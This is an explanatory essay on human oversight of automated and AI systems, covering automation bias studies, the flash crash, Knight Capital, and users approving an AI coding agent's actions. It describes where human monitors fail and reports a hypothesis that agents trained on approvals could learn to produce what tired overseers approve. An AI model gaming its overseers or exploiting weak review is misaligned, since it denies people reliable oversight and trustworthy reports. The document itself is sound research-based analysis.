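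Billings (1991) wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* in response to a new kind of accident, in which an automatic device had either failed or worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. Crews had also come to rely on devices meant only as a backup. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, for example, the crews had apparently not checked that the aircraft was set up for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. Billings did not think automation had made flying more dangerous overall, since accident rates had been stable or falling.

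He also described a success that supports leaving authority with pilots. After ground proximity warnings came into use in 1975, far fewer crews accidentally flew working aircraft into the ground. These systems only warn the pilot, who has to fly the manoeuvre. Warnings can therefore help prevent many accidents when trained people have enough time to act on them.

Another argument for the principle is about responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings saying that nobody can hold air traffic controllers responsible for something they don't have full authority over. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports a similar concern about pilots. Under US rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight, however much of it is automated. Pritchett points out that pilots can delegate authority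 to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility. After delegating authority, they are expected to notice subtle problems and take over instantly.

Inagaki and Sheridan draw the opposite conclusion from the link between authority and responsibility. They argue that it may be unwise to blame a person who had extremely little time to respond merely because that person held all the authority. Theirs seems the stronger argument when the window is shorter than almost anyone's response time, because giving people authority they can't use protects no one and may mainly determine who gets blamed. Someone must still answer for the result when the machine has authority, and that responsibility should lie mostly with the people who designed the system and chose the window.

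William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation whom Inagaki quotes, gives another argument against the principle. People need a machine's help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they are least able to ask for it or supervise it. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people managed their resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch on the automation, and another found a slight disadvantage when the computer chose. Other experiments suggest that the computer's choice may be better when workload rises suddenly, and that tired people are less likely to switch on automation that would help them. Overall, these results fit dividing authority by time and workload better than always giving it to the person or always to the computer.

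The best way to divide decisions between people and automation also depends on what the designers want to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated how operators and automation would deal with a burst tube in a nuclear power plant. The work took the least time when the computer announced each action and gave the operators a short time to veto it. The operators' mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and then told them.

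Defenders of human authority can reasonably object to all of these calculations because nobody may know how often the machine is wrong. If a machine handles 1,000 test cases without an error, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. To show that an automatic brake misjudges fewer than one safe situation in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 safe test cases without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Inagaki accepts that computers can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If people have to watch constantly for such failures, giving the machine authority adds to their work.

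But the person's error rate in a rare emergency is usually unknown too, as the 737 MAX shows. Not knowing the machine's error rate is therefore a good reason to limit the damage that either can do, but not enough reason to leave every decision to a person. Soft protection limits the damage from steering errors, and an independent sensor limits it for software like MCAS.

When people have more time, designers have mostly left decisions to them. A committee of the US National Research Council considered future air traffic control and, after much debate, favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to make the decisions, apart from some uses of decision aids. More recently, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues designed a digital assistant that takes over only non-critical support tasks from air traffic controllers as demand changes. In a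 prototype cockpit described in the University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, the pilot flies while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. This reverses the usual roles, so the pilot does not have to take over after a long period of monitoring.

Even if the error rates were known exactly, people would still have to judge how many needless emergency stops are acceptable to prevent one crash, because the expected-value test takes as given how harmful each is. They can make, debate and change this judgement long before the car is on the road, much as they can set limits in advance for software and markets.

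## Do people catch automated mistakes when they do have time?

Extra time helps people catch automated mistakes only if they can tell that the machine is wrong. To do that, they need information that doesn't come from the machine, enough skill to interpret it and some reason to doubt the machine's answer. A doctor with ten minutes to check an AI's diagnosis can read the case, find a wrong answer plausible and approve it, failing as badly as a driver who runs out of time with only three seconds to take over.

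*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, more than 12 minutes each. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and could ignore the AI's advice. The group whose advice had no planted errors scored about 85%, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%.

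### Override as a detection problem

This problem is usually called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

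Researchers can measure how well people override by treating the machine's errors as signals to detect. Overriding a wrong decision is then a hit, accepting it is a miss, and overriding a correct decision is a false alarm. Suppose that there are two possible answers and the machine is right with probability r. If the reviewer overrides a share H of its wrong decisions and a share F of its correct ones, then

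accuracy of person and machine together = r · (1 − F) + (1 − r) · H.

A reviewer who catches a share H of the machine's errors and overrides a share F of its correct decisions improves on the machine's accuracy, r, only if (1 − r) · H is greater than r · F. When the machine is right 90% of the time, H must be more than nine times F. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors but also overrides 10% of the correct decisions lowers the accuracy from 90% to 87%.

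*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

Extra time could raise the hit rate by helping people tell good decisions from bad ones, or merely by making them more willing to object, which would raise false alarms too. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity,

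d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. If people override right and wrong decisions equally often, d′ is zero, however often they object.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. This may be partly because they were more willing to object. Doubt also makes people slow down, so the extra time may not have caused the rejections.

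### When missing an error is reasonable

A reviewer can miss all of a machine's errors without being biased. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 69% of the time. A reviewer who knows only these averages should always accept the machine's answer, and so will catch none of its errors.

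Now suppose the same reviewer can tell easy cases from hard ones, and is right 98% of the time in the easy half and 62% in the hard half. If they override the machine only in easy cases, they catch 49% of its errors and reject 1% of its correct decisions. Joint accuracy rises to 94%, even though the reviewer's overall accuracy hasn't changed, because they override only when they are likely to be right.

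Better evidence of bias comes from people who do worse with wrong advice than with none. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which physicians reading electrocardiograms were more accurate with correct advice than with no advice, but far less accurate with wrong advice. It also reports that experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of incorrect advice on mammograms. But Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found no automation bias when people classified blurred images (*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*).

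Reviewers also have less reason to doubt a machine that rarely fails. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more reliable machine can therefore leave its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators review AI agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful. That finding draws on expert interviews and other research, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is.

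### Physicians and an AI that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, tested how physicians respond when an AI deteriorates. The AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, according to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026).

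When the AI was 90% reliable, physicians would have scored 90% by accepting every answer. They scored 81%, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least nine cases out of 100. In the last block the AI was always wrong, and physicians often overrode it, but not reliably: they gave the correct answer in 58% of cases.

Even so, only 12.5% of them (six people) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% (18 people) said so when asked directly. Many must have overridden one answer after another without concluding that the AI had failed. Recognising the failure matters more than any single override, because it would lead someone to switch the system off or report it.

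Some of the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was small, so the gap might be partly due to chance. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, so an early judgement may have rested on confusing evidence.

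Neely points out that the laboratory task tested one skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real failures are less abrupt. The last point makes the result more worrying, because a gradual failure should be harder to notice than a sudden one.

### What extra time changes

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how long people had to decide. After some training, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 trials, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, creating an error that participants knew enough to spot. People overrode 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

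On the other 28 trials, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so extra time had not simply made them more inclined to disagree. If we use that 10% as an estimate of the false alarm rate, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.7 with the extra time.

But the AI also made errors that the researchers had not planted, on seven of those 28 trials, and extra time did not clearly make people disagree with it more often on those seven. People could catch the planted errors by looking longer because those errors contradicted the facts on the screen. When the facts themselves suggest the wrong answer, more time may only make the reviewer more confident in it.

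In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues hid three useful facts from the AI but showed them to the participants. Some participants worked alone with 25 seconds per student. Others saw the AI's prediction and had either about 18 seconds for every student or 10 seconds for some and 25 for others. The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction.

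| Group | Time on these trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.8% |
| AI, fixed time | 18 s | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 s | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 s | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw that its confidence was low | 25 s | 43.8% |

Giving people seven more seconds raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. A label saying that the AI was unsure added six, perhaps because it gave people a reason to use the time. We can't tell from this design what the label would have done without the extra seconds. Both gains were much smaller than the 24-point drop in accuracy from seeing a wrong answer, which occurred even when people had as much time as those working alone.

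Following the AI helped in other trials, and overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including people who worked alone. When the AI was wrong but confident, people without AI were right only 29.8% of the time. More checking would not make them useful reviewers of those cases, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 participants logic puzzles in which they applied a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw a timer with a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The next table combines the results with those for the planted errors in Rastogi's first experiment.

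| Share of faulty advice that people followed | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, AI's answer first | 52% | 33% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, AI's answer first | 59% | 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | 44% | 36% |

In the alien task, time pressure lowered average accuracy only from 77% to 74% when people saw the AI's answer first, compared with a drop from 66% to 51% for people without AI. Relying on a fairly good AI under a deadline is sensible if the aim is a high average, but it is a poor way to catch the AI's mistakes. An organisation that looks only at the average won't see that problem.

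In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off for the same people. After working under time pressure, people stayed fast even when the timer was off. An overseer used to clearing a queue quickly may also not slow down on a quiet day.

#### Later experiments

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology staff, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly indicated whether the image met that threshold.

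In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong judgement after seeing wrong advice. The rate was the same with and without the countdown. The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good, although it made the estimates more accurate on average. Some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, but we can't tell how many because no group repeated the task without AI.

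To measure how far the experts moved towards the AI, Rosbach and colleagues used

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI's| + |final − own|),

where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. When experts did switch to the wrong side, they ended up 19 percentage points from the truth without time pressure and 28 with it. That looks like a large difference, but it compares 19 cases with 19 others that varied widely, so it could be chance.

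Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 military cadets and officers to play drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide on an attack. The only effect they report on attack rates came from the type of scenario, although they had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, people's ratings of how responsible they felt fell from 75 to 69 when an AI gave advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had less time. These drops are small, but people who feel less responsible may also have less reason to look for errors.

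The same paper describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The experiments suggest that extra seconds help most when the evidence is in view and people know how to use it. Almost all the experiments compare one short deadline with another, so they can't show whether an hour is better than ten minutes.

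### Who should answer first?

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that people with more time for their final decision were more likely to follow the AI, which seems to contradict Rastogi's result.

The timing of the AI's answer probably explains this. Cao's participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they tended to stick to it, while Rastogi's participants saw the AI's answer as they were making up their minds. In both experiments, extra time made it easier to move away from the answer they started with. More time should therefore produce more overrides when the machine answers first, but it may produce fewer when the person answers first, because people use the time to reconsider their own view.

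Judging first has clear advantages in some settings. In Swaroop's alien task, it reduced the share of faulty advice that people followed under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but increased their time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds. It most helped people who generally relied heavily on the AI, raising their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. Other people took longer and were about as accurate either way. These comparisons between groups come from an exploratory analysis, so they need a separate test.

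Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) found a similar benefit when people screened luggage X-rays for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Less time harmed performance when the automated advice came before people inspected the image, but not when it came afterwards. In most conditions, the person and machine together still did worse than the machine alone.

The heart-sound study and at least one other suggest that cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) says that it usually reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of it failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

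Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can get it wrong if their evidence is poor. If the AI then gives the same wrong answer, they may feel more certain of it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) calls this false confirmation.

Keeping people independent of the machine can also make them less accurate when the machine is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This group showed less sign of overreliance, but scored 25 points lower than the first group on questions the AI got right.

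A pause can be a simpler alternative if it comes at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported high trust in an AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They relied on the AI more appropriately and became more accurate. When trust was low, the researchers instead delayed the recommendation by ten seconds and showed a message that the AI was thinking. This delay, which gave people no recommendation to examine while they waited, did not help.

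### Reviews too short to be real

Some reviews are so short that the reviewer can't have checked much. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation was based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers interviewed also said that the system had been wrong about 10% of the time in a sample that was checked.

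At normal reading speed, a person can read about 560 to 900 characters in 20 seconds. But what the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man who shares a name with a militant or uses a phone that once belonged to one. The investigation describes both as sources of error. An officer who checked only the target's sex would miss those mistakes even with 20 minutes.

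The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The two accounts differ on whether anyone independently examined the targets, and outsiders cannot settle that without records of the reviews.

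In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

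Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to the investigation, the doctors did not open the medical records, and nobody can read one in 1.2 seconds. People in the word-sorting test needed about a second to classify a single word.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, matches codes by simple sorting instead of AI, and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. If the software only matches codes, it may also be right about most of these claims. But a doctor who sees only the mismatch that the software found has no independent information, because only the patient's medical record would show that an unusual patient needed the test.

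Unlike a fatal strike, an insurance denial can be reversed on appeal, which gives a human much longer to override it. This protection depends on patients appealing, and ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected only about 5% to do so.

A long average review time is only weak evidence that reviewers are checking, although a very short one is strong evidence that they aren't. The physicians in the trial with planted errors had 12 minutes per case and still did worse. Neely suggests testing reviewers more directly by slipping known errors into their cases and counting how many they catch. Adding cases known to be correct would also show the false alarm rate.

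### Do older adults rely more on automation?

Most of the evidence on age comes from research on simpler automated aids, and it is mixed. Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) tested younger and older adults with a computer aid for managing medication. The older adults trusted the aid more and were less confident in their own performance. In a second experiment, older adults relied on the aid more and made more automation-related errors. A signal detection analysis showed that they were less sensitive to the aid's failures, so their errors did not come only from being more willing to accept its advice.

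Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) found a smaller difference between 60 younger and 60 older adults. Participants steered a simulated combine harvester while an imperfect alarm warned them of obstacles. Both age groups learned to discount the alarm when it often went off for no reason, and to keep watch themselves when it often missed obstacles, but the older adults took longer to adjust. That delay could matter if a machine suddenly starts to fail, as the AI did in the heart-sound study.

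Costs may also affect the age groups differently. In an experiment by Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008), people relied less on a decision aid when mistakes were expensive and more when checking was expensive, but older adults adjusted less than younger ones.

Experience, by contrast, can reduce reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience. Pathology staff with more than 15 years' experience would thus score 0.18 lower than those with less than five years'. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, and the analysis did not include age. Still, the result suggests that a veteran pathologist may rely on automation less than younger colleagues do, while a retired person with an unfamiliar medication aid may rely on it more than younger users do. Confidence might explain part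 of the effect of experience, since experts who were surer of their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

The diffusion model gives some reason to expect slower checking to catch more errors, because a more cautious person's initial leaning has less effect on their decision. If people of every age lean towards "accept" as much as in the earlier example, a 20-year-old would correctly override a wrong decision 78% of the time, a 60-year-old 84% and an 80-year-old 80%. By this calculation, greater caution helps at 60, but much of the benefit is lost by 80 because evidence builds up more slowly.

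Experiments offer only indirect support. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who followed more faulty advice also tended to answer faster. But their correlations (−0.04 and −0.02) are much too small to be as significant as the paper states, so the strength of the link is unclear. Time and accuracy were almost unrelated in the washing machine task, and Harty's older participants reported fewer of their own errors.

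People can be slow because they are comparing the evidence carefully, but also because they are struggling with small print, learning an unfamiliar screen or rereading facts they have forgotten. Only careful comparison is likely to expose a machine's mistake. Older people in the medication study were also born long before home computers, so people who reach the same age today may trust automation differently. To settle the question for current AI, researchers would need to give younger and older reviewers the same planted errors, with and without a deadline, and count false alarms as well as errors caught.

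## How can people oversee systems that act too fast or too often for case-by-case review?

Suppose a bank's software makes 600 loan decisions an hour, and an employee needs three minutes to check one properly. To check them all, the bank needs

reviewers = decisions per hour × minutes per review / 60 = 600 × 3 / 60 = 30.

If a system makes 600 decisions an hour, a single reviewer who can check 20 an hour sees 1 in 30. Checking all 600 would leave the reviewer six seconds for each, enough to read about 170 to 270 characters.

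None of these decisions is urgent, so the bank's problem is volume, while a stock exchange's problem is speed. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, told senators in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the fastest exchanges could accept an order, carry it out and reply in under a thousandth of a second. A person needs about 240 times as long just to press a button when an expected light comes on. The bank can hire 30 reviewers to handle its volume, but an exchange that hired more people would not make any of them react faster.

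Volume can also put slower people at a disadvantage even when no single case has a deadline. At the speeds Jin and colleagues measured, 600 important grid choices an hour would fully occupy 3.3 students or 9.3 older adults.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

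At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures (75,000 contracts that track the S&P 500 share index). The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one on this scale, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster. Shortly before the low point, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

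At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Nobody could have worked out the cause of the fall in five seconds. A pause that short mainly gives trading programs time to reset and new orders time to arrive. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

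In the share market, people did get time to think, with mixed results. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. They had to consider whether the price data were wrong, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. These were sensible questions, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers and sold for as little as a penny. Some firms switched to manual trading, but their staff could follow only some shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. By about 3 p.m., after people had checked their data and systems, most prices were back to normal.

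A pause can therefore protect one firm but harm the market if many firms pause separately. A halt for everyone avoids this because no one has to trade after the others have left. US markets now have several such halts. The table draws on the CFTC head's *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (2010), the law firm Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) and the SEC's account of the market-wide rules.

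| Market | What triggers the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini futures | Waiting orders could set off a chain of further orders | 5 seconds |
| A single share | The price moves too far outside its permitted band and does not return within 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| All US shares | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |

A fifteen-minute trading halt is long enough for people to read the news, call a colleague and withdraw an order. The first market-wide halts, introduced after the 1987 crash, lasted one or two hours, according to the SEC.

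The 15-minute halt took effect four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. DerivSource reports that a World Federation of Exchanges study found that, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, and four halts are a small sample.

Halts also have a drawback, since nobody can sell during one, including people who urgently need the money. Investors who fear being locked in have a reason to sell just before prices reach the threshold, which could push prices towards it.

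### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, staff at the US broker Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, and the firm still lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the server therefore kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million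 trades, at about 1,500 per second.

No one could have reviewed those trades individually, but a single decision to disconnect the system would have stopped them all. Staff also had warnings. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and no software enforced it. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the problem came from.

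Knight's staff tried to fix the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the quarter-second difference between the average 20-year-old and the average 60-year-old in the word-sorting test would have cost about $40,000. Not knowing when to disconnect cost far more than slow reactions could have. An enforced limit would have taken effect sooner than any person could have acted. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed a $2 million limit within the first second.

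### Approving what an AI agent does

Individual users of AI agents also face the volume problem. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required users to approve each action by default, though they could let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

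Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A person's speed matters more when the agent no longer waits for approval. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so users often have little time to notice a mistake and interrupt.

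The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence of careful oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions were not overrides of a bad action. The study covered people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using the agent about five times a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.

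Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may provide the least oversight on the tasks that are hardest to check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that automated review would replace most permission requests by default for many customers. The company reported that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad.

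A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated review blocked 89%. People rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

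The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated review missed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the testers would still have had to answer every request. The combination would have been much safer than either alone if people and software had missed different commands.

Anthropic says the automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose different settings for different work and because an AI model graded the harm.

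Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent, and an agent that rarely stops to ask can do more work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also gave no figure for how often the automated review blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the review's advantage came from being stricter. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

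Users are more critical when they judge something larger. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference probably reflects taste, since people may reject a harmless plan because they dislike it. Still, reviewing one plan takes less attention than reviewing a hundred steps, though the agent may do something that wasn't in the plan.

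### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who answer a long series of approval requests stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening. They then become less able to judge the agent, even though they remain responsible for catching its mistakes.

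Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents could learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described much of this problem in automated industrial plants, decades before AI agents existed. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored a plant for a long time may be a beginner again. That person usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than normal.

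Knowledge of the current situation also fades. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that preparation. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens, so constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem.

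Bainbridge also argued that people asked to check a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than they can are unable to follow its decisions in real time, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose answer should count when the person and the computer disagree.

When Bainbridge was writing, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. She worried that the plants relied on skills that later generations would not have. Such skills are a reason to value older overseers even if they are slower. A 60-year-old programmer who wrote code for decades before agents arrived may notice a strange change that a faster young colleague has never learned to recognise. This advantage will fade if the older programmer also stops writing code.

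People might adapt to supervising agents as they did to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ because a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the work continues. Anthropic's data partly support both views. Experienced users change how they supervise and interrupt more, which looks like adaptation, but the testers became much worse at catching dangerous commands within a single session. The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill, for which Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, along with reports from users.

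Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole, so that one larger decision replaces many small requests. This suits work that people can undo, but the review comes too late if the agent has already emailed a customer.

Mitchell and colleagues, like Neely, would also plant known errors among the cases. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was artificially made to fail more often. But reviewers can be told in advance that the queue contains some test cases, and their answers to those cases need not affect the real system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to monitor and rate their staff.

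### What can replace case-by-case review?

People can make some decisions before the system runs, when they have time to think. For example, futures exchanges reject orders that are priced too far from the last trade or exceed a maximum size. Gensler put these limits at about 1% and 2,000 contracts for the E-Mini. Such limits work at machine speed, but they block some legitimate actions, and somebody has to keep them up to date.

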